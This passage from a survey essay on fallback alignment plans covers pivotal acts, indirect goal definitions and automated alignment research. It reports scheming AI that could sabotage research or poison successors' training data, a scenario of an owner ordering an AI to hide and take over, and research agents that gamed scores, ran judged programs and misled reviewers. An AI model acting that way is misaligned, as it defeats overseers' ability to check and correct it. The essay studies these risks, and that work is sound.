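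The comparison is useful as long as each layer stops some failures that the others miss. An AI that can outthink everyone responsible for the layers might get past all of them with one plan. Layers therefore work better against AI that is somewhat beyond human ability than against a full superintelligence. They could still give people more time, and unlike a pivotal act, they don't require anyone to build a dangerous system first.

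### Several obedient AIs

Even a world that had solved alignment might need something like a pivotal act. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first very capable AIs to follow orders, partly because the people in charge of them like power. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first owner cannot stop everyone else without great risk, perhaps of nuclear war, and may hesitate. More people then acquire AIs that can improve themselves, and sooner or later one of those people tells an AI to hide, grow stronger and take over.

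Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that people play only once. All the owners would be better off if everyone held back, but the first to attack probably wins, and a successful attack leaves nobody able to retaliate. Decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the attacker is likely to be one of the worst owners.

The number of owners matters a great deal. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of attacking in any year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody attacks for T years is then

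0.999ⁿᵀ,

where n is the number of owners. With five owners, the chance of fifty peaceful years is about 78%. With a hundred, it is less than 1%. Herd notes that the world has survived the nuclear standoff so far, but with only nine nuclear powers. He thinks a handful of governments with obedient superintelligences could also survive for a while, though not indefinitely.

One reader found a contradiction in this. If the first attacker can win for good, then a pivotal act must be feasible too, because both involve defeating every rival. Herd accepted that the two need the same abilities, but answered that a feasible act could still be bloody, so responsible owners may put it off until somebody worse goes first. This seems right, and it means his argument depends on some owners being more ruthless than others as much as on the technology.

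Whether a pre-emptive pivotal act is necessary also depends on whether attackers have the advantage. Herd cites Eli Tyre, who reached a similar conclusion by asking what a war between AIs would be like. According to Tyre, the act is necessary if such a war would favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if people could prepare the decisive weapons cheaply or in secret. Where attacks are expensive and easy to see coming, several powers might deter one another. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can get past a real company's defences, but the company was not defending itself with a superintelligence, so the break-in is weak evidence about a war between equally capable AIs.

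A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suggested that a leading safe AI could protect people without shutting down its rivals. It could help make vaccines, threaten to disable any AI that attacked, and arrange agreements between states. It might also grow faster than the others because it started ahead. But the reader also noted that safety takes time and money, so a less careful project might overtake the leader.

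Herd has found no workable way to keep the peace among many owners. He hopes that the first few people to control superhuman AIs will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AIs to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely. They could then work on an AI with good values of its own. Enforcing the moratorium would still be a pivotal act, but a small coalition would carry it out, with some chance of public support. The coalition would have to form quickly, because each new owner makes agreement harder.

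## Define the AI's goal indirectly

A coalition that enforced a moratorium would still have to decide what the next superintelligence should pursue. In some backup plans, the programmers describe a process for finding good values rather than the values themselves, and the AI works out what the process would conclude. Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of referring an AI to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. CEV is also indirect, but it needs the wishes of all humanity, whereas a backup plan needs a process that a few programmers can describe quickly.

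A goal can be easy to define but very hard to compute. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares such a goal to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could count them, but the definition picks out exactly one number, and mathematicians can estimate that about one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the numbers in that range is prime. Similarly, an AI told to do what a certain person would recommend after a thousand years of thought might start with a rough guess and improve it as it became more capable.

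### Dai's simulated Earths

Dai's own example in 2011 was a goal of this kind. The seed AI would improve itself and take over enough of the universe to have enormous computing power. It would then simulate the whole Earth many times, with different random seeds, for years or decades into the future, while a team of people watched. Many of the outcomes might be incomprehensible or dangerous to look at, so the team would mostly judge each society by how it had reached its outcome. They would stop simulations that were going badly. If none was good enough, they could start again with a message telling the inhabitants what had gone wrong last time. Eventually the team would choose one simulation, and the AI would release it into the real world. Dai did not explain what releasing a world involves, but presumably the AI would remake the real Earth to match it.

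This approach is attractive because the team need not know in advance what a good future looks like. They only have to recognise a society that is approaching the problem sensibly. One reader thought a single simulation would be enough if its stars blinked out an order to give the Singularity Institute as many projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project as it asked for.

Another reader doubted that the AI could run the simulations at all. No machine can exactly simulate its own behaviour faster than it behaves, so an AI cannot work through a future that contains itself, or an equally capable AI, before that future arrives. The AI might plan to shut down afterwards, but in many of the simulated worlds somebody would then build another one, and the simulation could not get past that point. Someone replied that an AI using 1% of its hardware could run 99 copies of itself at once. That would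 let it try more possibilities in parallel, but no single copy would run any faster. The doubter agreed that an approximate simulation could be faster, but he saw no reason to trust one made by a seed AI, which would be much cleverer than people but still far from all-knowing. Weather forecasts can be useful despite their approximations because their errors do not destroy life on Earth, as an error in this simulation could.

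Dai seems to need the simulations only to provide possible histories to choose from, not to forecast the future, so this objection does not seem decisive. The histories need not include the AI that runs the simulations, and if that AI already controls the real world, people can wait for a slow simulation to finish.

The same difficulty arose when Dai was asked how the team could avoid choosing a society that does well for several decades and then collapses. He suggested letting each simulation run until its inhabitants had safely built a superintelligence of their own, and releasing it only then. But some societies would build hostile superintelligences instead, and the team would have to recognise and stop these without being fooled.

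The simulated people also matter morally. A thousand simulated Earths would contain about eight trillion of them. Dai proposed saving the random seeds so that the AI could recreate everyone from the abandoned worlds once the future was secure. This partly answers the objection that ending a simulation kills the people in it, but it doesn't address any suffering they experienced before the team ended it.

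Finally, somebody has to turn the wish into a utility function, which Dai admitted would still be quite complex. "Simulate" has to mean creating a world with real minds in it, and "choose" has to exclude a choice that the AI obtained by drugging or flattering the team. An AI that scores well when people choose a world has a reason to manipulate them. In a similar plan, an AI may act only if a simulated human agrees. The sarcastic critic in the thread described how that AI might drive the human insane with a series of harmless-looking questions.

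### One person with centuries to think

Seven months after Dai's post, Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, replaced the many Earths with one person thinking for a very long time. His definition comes to something like this:

U(w) = the score that H would give to world w after time T in environment E.

H is a mathematical model of a particular person's brain. E is a simulated place to live and work, with an extremely powerful computer in it, and T is centuries or more. All of this is a definition, like the one about primes, so nobody has to run it. The AI tries to make U as high as it can.

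Christiano did not think this was an adequate solution, but he claimed that it was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats and not obviously cause a disaster. In *Indirect decision theory*, he also considers having the person score the AI's actions instead of whole worlds, but he is unsure whether that would be satisfactory.

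Most of the disagreement was about how the AI would behave before it knew what U was. Christiano hoped that an AI as clever as a person would understand what the definition was meant to describe, since people can, and would realise that it could learn a lot about U by watching people or asking them. One commenter on Dai's *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* argued that the AI would protect the definition from tampering even before it knew what U was, because it could not pursue the goal if somebody changed it. But he expected that the AI would probably use the Earth for something else in the meantime. He suggested mentioning the recent state of the Earth in the definition, so that the AI would have a reason to record it first.

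Dai objected that this kind of AI has to become superhumanly powerful before it can solve its philosophical problems, so its makers cannot test it safely and it may do something terrible before it becomes wise. He was right, though his own simulated Earths have the same problem. The commenter replied that the makers could test the AI and the person separately. They could check that the AI pursues simpler definitions whose answers they already know, and they could test the person once uploading exists. But Dai thought it fairly likely that brain-like AI would come before faithful uploads. If it does, the testable version will arrive too late to be a backup plan.

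### How the person could go wrong

Any model of a brain leaves something out, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that every omission is a hidden decision about ethics. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so a modeller might leave out hunger. But people may care about the starving partly because they can suffer from hunger themselves. The modeller could compromise by including hunger but having the modelled person make no decisions while hungry. That is a moral judgement too, and people might have to make hundreds like it before the AI could start.

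Choosing the person raises similar problems. Someone too foolish would fail however long they thought, and one reader asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person was capable enough. Choosing one person to decide for everyone would also be extremely controversial. Simulating many people and looking for agreement among them might help, but it makes the plan more like CEV.

Over centuries of thinking, the person might go mad, or settle early on a mistaken theory and spend the rest of the time defending it. The choice of person would matter less if everyone eventually reached the same conclusions. One participant in a later discussion was 60% confident that nearly everybody would, including Mao Zedong, given enough rationality. That leaves a 40% chance that the choice matters enormously. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* raised the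 possibility that status games make some people want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. The same commenter liked that Christiano's design does not depend on any particular theory of what morality is.

The AI might also interfere. It is optimizing for a high score, so if the person inside can predict its behaviour, that behaviour could influence them to define a goal that is easy to satisfy. One remedy is to seal the person off from all information about the AI. But they may later want that information, since it is hard to write good instructions for a machine without thinking about what it will do with them.

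*An argument against indirect normativity* leaves its argument vague because LessWrong banned the subject, but the discussion below it is about blackmail by other minds. Someone who spends centuries with a vast computer may understand distant or hypothetical superintelligences well enough to respond to their threats. According to the post, Christiano agreed that the problem was serious. One reply was that blackmailers could take over any AI that has no defence against blackmail, however its makers define its goal. Another was that the people doing the reflecting can notice the danger as easily as LessWrong readers can, and refuse to bargain until they know how to do it well. This second reply is reasonable if they notice the danger in time.

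Some critics thought the construction avoided the problem. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that it leaves all the details of value extrapolation to uploads. It proposes instead that neuroscientists find out how people make decisions, improve that procedure by its own standards, and give the result to an AI. Another reader compared Christiano's plan to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to the problem. He could see no reason to do it unless we were very short of time and had tremendous computing power. But that is fairly close to the emergency Dai was asking about.

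### Asking other superintelligences

Christiano's AI defers to a person. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) instead considers an AI that defers to superintelligences elsewhere in this universe or in others, in the hope that some of them have values close to human ones. Bostrom meant this approach for people who could not work out CEV in time.

In the original version, the AI copies whatever it believes alien superintelligences would build. It is hard to define what counts as a copy. To people, a small man is more like a large man than a cylinder of the large man's size and mass is, but by a crude physical measure the cylinder is more similar. In another version, the AI imagines a message appearing in front of an alien superintelligence, describing the AI's situation and asking for a program to run. It then runs the program it thinks the alien would send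 back. That program might carry out the wishes of the civilisation that built the alien, or the alien's own wishes. Programmers would have to define "superintelligence" well enough for the AI to find one in its own picture of the world, and define what it would mean for the alien to receive a message that is never sent.

Bostrom's new idea was to have the AI take part in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do its part. To make the AI a good trading partner, its programmers would give it a porous value, which concerns what happens across an enormous volume of space but takes very few resources to satisfy in any one place. The AI cannot satisfy such a value alone, but others can easily help. Bostrom's example is a wish for at least one "cookie", perhaps a particular one-megabyte file, in every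 Hubble volume (roughly the region that one observer could ever see). Alien superintelligences would make the file in return for some influence over what the AI does in its own region. Those with a little goodwill toward other species could use that influence to have the AI look after the people on Earth.

He combined the porous value with an ordinary goal. Leaving out a tiny extra term, and assuming the ordinary goal has a positive score, the formula is

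U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂),

where U₁ is the score on the ordinary goal, U₂ is the fraction of alien superintelligences that make the cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. Suppose the programmers aim for CEV, fail, and get an AI that wants paperclips and controls 10¹¹ galaxies. With γ at 0.1, persuading 1% of the aliens to make cookies multiplies the AI's score by 1.001, so it should be willing to give up about 0.1% of its galaxies, or 10⁸. (Bostrom writes 10⁹, which does not follow from his formula.) Say the aliens capture 1% of that gain, 1% of them care about people at all, and concern for people has 1% of the influence over what those aliens do. People then get 100 galaxies. That is a very small share but a great deal of room, and many human values need only limited resources.

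The cookie must be easy to program and take few resources to make. A superintelligence must be able to guess what it is, perhaps after trying a septillion files, but a human-level civilisation must not, because it could then make the cookie without being able to offer anything useful in return. Bostrom explains why the human genome would not work as a cookie for attracting aliens that came from people like us. In a sparsely populated universe, nobody else would have our DNA, so nobody could make the cookie. A universe crowded enough for somebody to share our DNA would also contain AIs that want nearly every other possible genome. Any alien could then make almost any genome and find an AI to trade with, so the cookie would not single out humanlike traders.

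The scoring rule can also go wrong. If U₂ is the fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, and only one volume in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence, no trade can change U₂ enough to matter. If U₂ is the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie, aliens have a reason to copy themselves to gain more influence over it. Bostrom would count only superintelligences that arose independently, though they would still have some reason to stop others from arising. And if plenty of other AIs already trade for the same cookies, ours may decide to offer nothing for them. Bostrom suggests counting only cookies made specifically to trade with our AI, but then we would have to program in a comparison with the number of cookies that would exist if it had wanted something else.

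The plan is no longer simple. "Independently arising superintelligence" may be easier to define than "what humanity would want if it knew more", but it is much less simple than a one-megabyte file. The plan also needs aliens to exist, some of them to be kind, and acausal trade to work. Bostrom answers that any good outcome might depend on acausal trade working cooperatively, even if nobody tries a Hail Mary. The name may fit a plan that depends on so much, though an EA Forum reader commenting on *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* thought it was misleading, because a Hail Mary in American football is a desperate long throw and Bostrom wants a high chance of a small win.

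### Mixing several goals

Utility diversification is the more practical half of Bostrom's paper, and it does not depend on aliens existing. If people cannot agree on one definition of what they value, or on one process for finding it, they can build an AI that gives some weight to each of the leading candidates. In Bostrom's example, the value of the universe depends on how many duck-like things it contains, but nobody knows whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. Choosing one definition at random gives a 50% chance of a worthless universe. An AI that values both can look for something that walks and quacks like a duck, though Bostrom says it would probably not be an actual duck. The result would be close to the best possible whichever definition is right.

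If programmers have five candidate goals, each with an independent 20% chance of including what people need, picking one gives a 20% chance of success, while mixing all five gives a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, that at least one good goal is included. But an AI that just adds up five scores may devote every galaxy to whichever score is easiest to raise, so the programmers would also have to limit each score or guarantee each goal a share. The other goals must also be harmless. Bostrom warns against including anything that might be evil, and a goal that needs the Earth's atoms would be nearly as bad. The case for mixing goals is weaker for people who think each additional happy mind is worth as much as the last, because for them a fifth of the universe is only a fifth as good.

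### An AI for everyone, or one that settles arguments

One reader of Dai's thread proposed building millions of nearly identical seed AIs, each with the utility function of one person, and leaving them to work out CEV together. He hoped that extrapolating one person's wishes would be much easier than combining everybody's. He also thought a hundred AIs would be safer than ten, because the survivors of a surprise attack could punish the attacker, and one would be safer than ten because there would be nobody to attack. Others pointed out that seed AIs improve themselves, so one with an early lead could defeat any number of rivals. One of the millions, such as a critic's hypothetical "OsamaBot", might also prefer blowing up the planet to the best deal it could negotiate. The critic thought a single AI could do the same job more safely by giving each person's values an equal slice of the universe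 and allowing trades between them.

Another reader suggested an AI arbitrator that would find two people who disagree, put arguments to them, and gain utility when both agreed that they agreed. Its makers would shut it down if it ever hinted at violence. Settling the same type of argument again would bring half as much utility as the first time, which discourages repetition but gives the AI a reason to provoke new types of argument. If it ran out of those, it could still gain unlimited utility by repeatedly settling an old one. The sarcastic critic expected it to fill the universe with stupid, quarrelling humans. It could also gain utility by tricking two people into agreeing.

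### Whether pointing is easier than specifying

Each of these goals refers to something outside the program that the AI has to identify correctly, such as a person, a choice or an alien mind. One reader of the 2011 thread asked how complicated it would be to point an AI to one person's brain at one moment and tell it to adopt that person's utility function. If doing so takes as much work as writing down human values, defining the goal indirectly saves no time.

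It may take less, because a brain is a physical object and people can record a lot about where it is and what it does, which they can't do with justice. But the programmers want the brain's considered judgement, and the example of hunger shows how many ethical questions come back when they try to separate that from everything else a brain does.

The best argument for pointing the AI to a process that defines its goal is that the process can correct some of the programmers' mistakes. If programmers write down only ten of Yudkowsky's 245 human drives, the goal leaves out the rest, but a person they point the AI to can remember the ones they forgot. For the same reason, Christiano thought an instruction like "when the time comes, ask people" was much less fragile than any description of values.

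This works only if the mistake leaves somebody able to correct it. A modelled person who has forgotten a fact can look it up. One who lacks the capacity for pity won't notice the lack, and may spend a thousand years building a careful philosophy without it. If the AI has modelled something that isn't a person at all, nobody in the model can object. So programmers don't have to describe all of human morality, but they do have to reproduce whatever makes people notice that they are wrong, and nobody knows exactly what that is.

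### Later versions

Christiano later proposed HCH, in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of that person, who can consult further copies. Each copy needs to think only briefly, so nobody has to stay sane through centuries of thinking. He thought HCH was the best way he knew to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely, but admitted that it had many problems.

In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson of the research group Orthogonal try to write out the mathematics of a complete indirect goal. In their plan, the AI points to data instead of a brain. A real person receives a large file, perhaps a gigabyte, and later writes another in reply. The AI then works out what the reply would have been if the first file had contained a different question, such as which utility function the AI should maximise. A reply can set up another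 round with a new question, so many short periods of thought can add up to a long one.

A gigabyte file of random data is about as easy to point to as anything could be, because the same data will almost certainly not occur anywhere else by chance. Even so, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* needs a function that separates the file from the rest of the world and finds the corresponding data in other possible worlds. The paper expects this function to return garbage in the vast majority of cases, and proposes it in the hope that the successes will outweigh the noise. The plan also assumes that programmers can give an AI a formula to maximise, while developers today instil goals through training.

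Another doubt is whether the answer should be a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences do not capture the full meaning of human values, and that some values may be impossible to measure on one scale. If so, Christiano's person could conclude after centuries of thought that no utility function is right, but would still have to give the AI one.

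## Have early AI systems do the alignment research

The leading AI developers mostly plan to leave the hardest thinking to AI systems that people can watch at work, rather than to a hypothetical person, as Christiano's indirect goal does. These systems are meant to be too weak to cause a catastrophe but strong enough to do research. They would work out how to align the next generation of AI, people would check the results, and that generation would do the same for its successor.

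*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a sequence of agents. People first satisfy themselves that Agent 0 is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Agent 0 and human researchers then study how to align a slightly more capable Agent 1, and estimate the chance that it is scheming. If the chance is low enough, the developer uses Agent 1 to help align Agent 2. People do a smaller share of the research each time. Nobody needs to know at the start how to align the last agent, provided each agent can help align the next.

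The plan could also provide far more researchers. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 600 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk in 2025. If a model can do their work, a developer can run thousands of copies.

Two 2025 essays by Joe Carlsmith, *AI for AI safety* and *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, make the fullest case for the plan. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, worries that AI could speed up work on making AI more capable while safety work still depends on people, who are few and work slowly. If AI does the safety work too, both can speed up.

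Carlsmith takes a modest first target from the alignment researcher Jan Leike: an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, because anyone who could align a superintelligence could also align something weaker. It is probably easier, and the resulting AI would help a great deal with the rest of the problem. This is a good reason to aim for such a system first, but it doesn't show that the system would be enough, and Carlsmith accepts that it might not be. Even then, he thinks, these AI researchers could produce evidence of the danger, which would help anyone trying to arrange a halt.

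### From Dai's readers to Superalignment

In 2011, one of Dai's readers suggested that a modestly improved AI could help its makers build CEV. But Dai's question assumed that seed AI was easy to build, so it was unclear why such an AI would stay modest long enough to be useful. Developers now have a partial answer, because their models do not become more capable overnight by rewriting themselves. A company has to decide to train the next model, and it can study and use the current one in the meantime.

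OpenAI turned the idea into a research programme in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever announced that they would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. AI would help people judge work that they could not judge alone, and automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for suspicious activity inside the models. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. The team gave itself four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

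The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One said nobody had defined the promise, so it could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

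That is evidence about whether a developer will give safety research the resources it needs, but hardly any evidence about whether the research would have worked. Safety work can keep up with capability only if it gets a large share of the developer's chips, which the developer could always use for its next product instead.

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer argues that a responsible developer following such a plan should aim for one of three outcomes: AI that makes its human researchers obsolete, a long pause, or giving up its lead. Giving up the lead is worth planning for because a developer may reach the limit of what it knows how to make safe. If it hasn't planned for that, it will probably train the next model anyway.

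### Weak teachers and strong students

People who supervise a superintelligence will be like a weak teacher with a much stronger student. Researchers can imitate this with two models. A small model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and a larger one learns from the labels. Ideally, the larger model uses what it already knows to see past its teacher's mistakes instead of copying them. The usual measure of success is

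performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score),

where the best possible score is what the larger model achieves if it learns from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the best possible score is 80%, a student that gets 70% has recovered half the gap.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The team included Leike, who had moved to Anthropic. To set a baseline, two of the team spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, using the task of judging which of two chatbot replies is better, and recovered 23% of the gap. The Claude copies recovered 97% in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

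The agents proposed their own ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and posted their findings on a shared forum. One method recovered 75% by checking how well each of the teacher's labels fitted the larger model's internal representation of the examples, then training on only the half that fitted best. A simpler method recovered 68% by starting with the labels the teacher was most confident about and adding the others later.

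The results carried over unevenly to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while the second best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the gain of half a point was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their way of extracting the larger model's own opinions was too crude. They may be right, but no test at production scale has succeeded so far.

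The comparison with the two researchers also favors the agents, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep results that scored well by luck. Some agents cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to be judging. Others worked out the correct label for a question by changing their answer to it and checking whether the overall score rose or fell. The team disqualified such entries, but nobody on it had predicted any of these tricks.

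People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. Anthropic says it picked this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. So the experiment shows that agents can do a lot of alignment research cheaply once someone has defined a numerical score for it.

### Repairing known faults

A second experiment was meant to make more of alignment measurable with such numbers. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), this is needed because safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents retrain small models to reduce ten familiar faults, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

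Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and an agent's score was the geometric mean of the improvements on them. With two benchmarks, the score is

√(a × b),

where a and b are the fractions of the possible improvement that the method achieved on each. A method that achieves 80% on one and nothing on the other scores zero, while one that achieves 40% on both scores 40%. An agent therefore gains nothing by fixing one symptom and neglecting another. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further benchmark secret from the agents.

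For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on the secret benchmark. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150, so the paper does not treat this as a direct comparison. A more telling result is that agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

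In the part of the experiment closest to the developers' plan, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

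This is an encouraging small-scale example of one step of the plan. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise its score on the same audit that produced the 65%. The audit covers ten known faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Human researchers seemed more necessary in *Aligning Autoresearch*, an October 2026 study in which agents had to create benchmarks instead of improving scores on existing ones. People still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. The two results are compatible, because agents may need a lot of help deciding what is worth measuring even if they need little help raising a score.

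### Research that people cannot check

A developer cannot safely put a possibly hostile superintelligence in charge of something important to see what it does, the way a programmer can run code to see whether it works. Researchers have to draw conclusions from indirect evidence, such as how a model behaves in tests or how weaker models respond to the same training.

Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people check them. Some research only has to raise a measured score. Some is like ordinary science, where experiments gradually expose bad ideas. The rest is conceptual, and people can check it only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy, where they have a much poorer record of reaching agreement. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts choosing what to measure, often the hardest part of an experiment, as conceptual work. He warns that developers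 could become better at making aligned systems than at measuring alignment. In that case, raising the best available score might do more harm than following their best guess about how to train the system.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggested that capability research might be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. Capability research eventually has to produce revenue, or chips and electricity, which anyone can count, and a company can try again after a failed experiment. Alignment research has to satisfy human judges, who may be wrong, and a serious failure may be final.

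Carlsmith replies that capability research has some of the same problem. Companies also want AI to produce business strategies and cancer treatments that are hard to judge, so they will spend heavily on better ways to judge them. He admits that they may succeed too late, after AI has already sped up its own development. His more useful reply is that developers can first automate the experimental work, which people can check fairly well, and use it to study how to check AI's work. Suppose people can judge answers to physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. They can train a model on the first level and see whether it does honest, competent work on the second. If it does, that is some evidence that it will do so on the third.

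Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt this will be enough. They argue that the plan could fail even if every AI system doing the research were trying to help. Developers train models partly on human approval, so where human judgement is unreliable, training removes the mistakes reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, an agent setting up a test might name a file "scheming test", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

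The individual results might all be correct and still add up to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Some invented numbers show how much depends on whether the papers share an assumption. Say there is a 50% chance beforehand that the agent is scheming, and a schemer has a 50% chance of passing each paper's test, while an honest agent always passes. If the tests are independent and the agent passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to

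0.5¹⁰ / (1 + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rest on the same false assumption, in which case a schemer passes every test. The chance that a schemer passes all ten is then about 0.101 instead of 0.001, and the chance that the agent is scheming falls only to

0.101 / 1.101 ≈ 9%.

A developer who overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than ninety. Human researchers also share assumptions, but copies of one model have nearly all of theirs in common.

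Other sciences recover from errors like this because later experiments expose them, but here the later experiment may be the release of the misaligned agent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the early notes from a finished project that the agents have never seen, then comparing their conclusions with what the original team found. They also suggest asking non-experts to judge research with AI help, then asking experts whether the judgements were right. These are sensible tests of whether AI help with checking works, but only up to the level of the best human experts. Carlsmith's first target doesn't require more than that, but the later agents in the sequence do.

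### Researchers with aims of their own

A scheming AI could sabotage its research, or hold back good ideas while appearing to do its best, which makes its work much harder to check. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a detective who believes a suspect's long and consistent alibi, partly because few people could invent one so detailed. A superintelligent suspect could invent one, so the detail would no longer be evidence that the alibi is true. Similarly, a reviewer who reliably catches honest mistakes in a colleague's code may miss a fault that the colleague has hidden.

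Leike is fairly hopeful about this. He says that each generation of models is better aligned than the last, and that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and more trustworthy. But in January, according to Transformer, he conceded that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman. Seth Herd thinks a chatbot's good behaviour is very little evidence of how a more capable system will behave when working independently. He also points out that a model may mislead people without scheming, because it may be overconfident in wrong conclusions.

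Some agents in the August experiment cheated. Chen and colleagues used other models to review 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same work to get another chance at a high score. In eight, the agent tried to mislead its reviewer, for instance by disguising a plan that the rules forbade. None of the cheating produced a winning method. This is reassuring about these agents, which were not trying very hard to avoid detection, but the count includes only the cheating that the monitors found. *Aligning Autoresearch* also reports that current research agents cannot reliably locate such cheating in a test designed for the purpose, so agents may be poor at catching one another's cheating.

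An unaligned AI doing alignment research could do more lasting damage through the training data it prepares for its successor. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers found that training data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Carlsmith sees three ways around scheming. It may not arise in the models that developers want to use, developers may learn to detect and prevent it, or they may get good research out of a schemer anyway. He finds the last option frightening because it relies almost entirely on people's ability to check the work. The first two are more likely to work for early agents than for later ones, but the plan needs every handover to succeed. If each handover independently had a 2% chance of passing control to a schemer unnoticed, the chance of at least one such failure in twenty handovers would be about one in three.

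### Whether there would be time

Carlsmith thinks there will probably be a period when somebody has AI that is good enough to do alignment research but not yet out of control. He argues that an AI able to escape human control would also be able to do expert alignment research, since it would eventually have to align its own successors. But the forecaster Ajeya Cotra has argued that this period may last a year or less.

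Suppose, for illustration, that aligning a superintelligence would take 30 years at today's pace, and that AI agents work 30 times as fast as people. If agents did all the work, they would finish in a year. If people had to do a tenth of it, perhaps by checking results, that part would still take three years, and the whole job would take 3.9. If capability research also had 30 years of work left but needed people for only a fiftieth of it, it would be finished in about 1.6 years. So better checking could save more time than faster agents would.

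Experiments may also become slower. The August agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training on one chip. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when models work on their own for days, and researchers to need many such runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment will keep improving but fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get.

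As with making people smarter, speeding up all research equally does not change which kind finishes first. The usual reply is that a developer can decide what its AI works on, so one with a lead can use some of it to move agents and chips from capability to alignment research for a few months. The Superalignment team's experience is a reason to doubt that a company will do this without outside pressure, and a company with close rivals may have no lead to use. Carlsmith wants developers both to automate alignment research and to hold back capabilities, which he thinks remains extremely important even if they do automate it.

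Cotton-Barratt concludes that safety researchers need not hurry the automation of experimental research. Companies will automate it anyway, because running alignment experiments takes nearly the same skills as running capability experiments. He thinks safety researchers would do better to prepare by working out what the agents should measure and collecting examples of good conceptual research for a model to learn from. If AI became good at conceptual alignment research, he thinks the problem would be more or less solved, because such an AI could also prepare the other kinds of work and judge how far to trust them. Until then, he sees experiments and repairs mainly as a way to keep each new system safe enough for the conceptual work to continue.

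## Aim to avoid the worst outcomes

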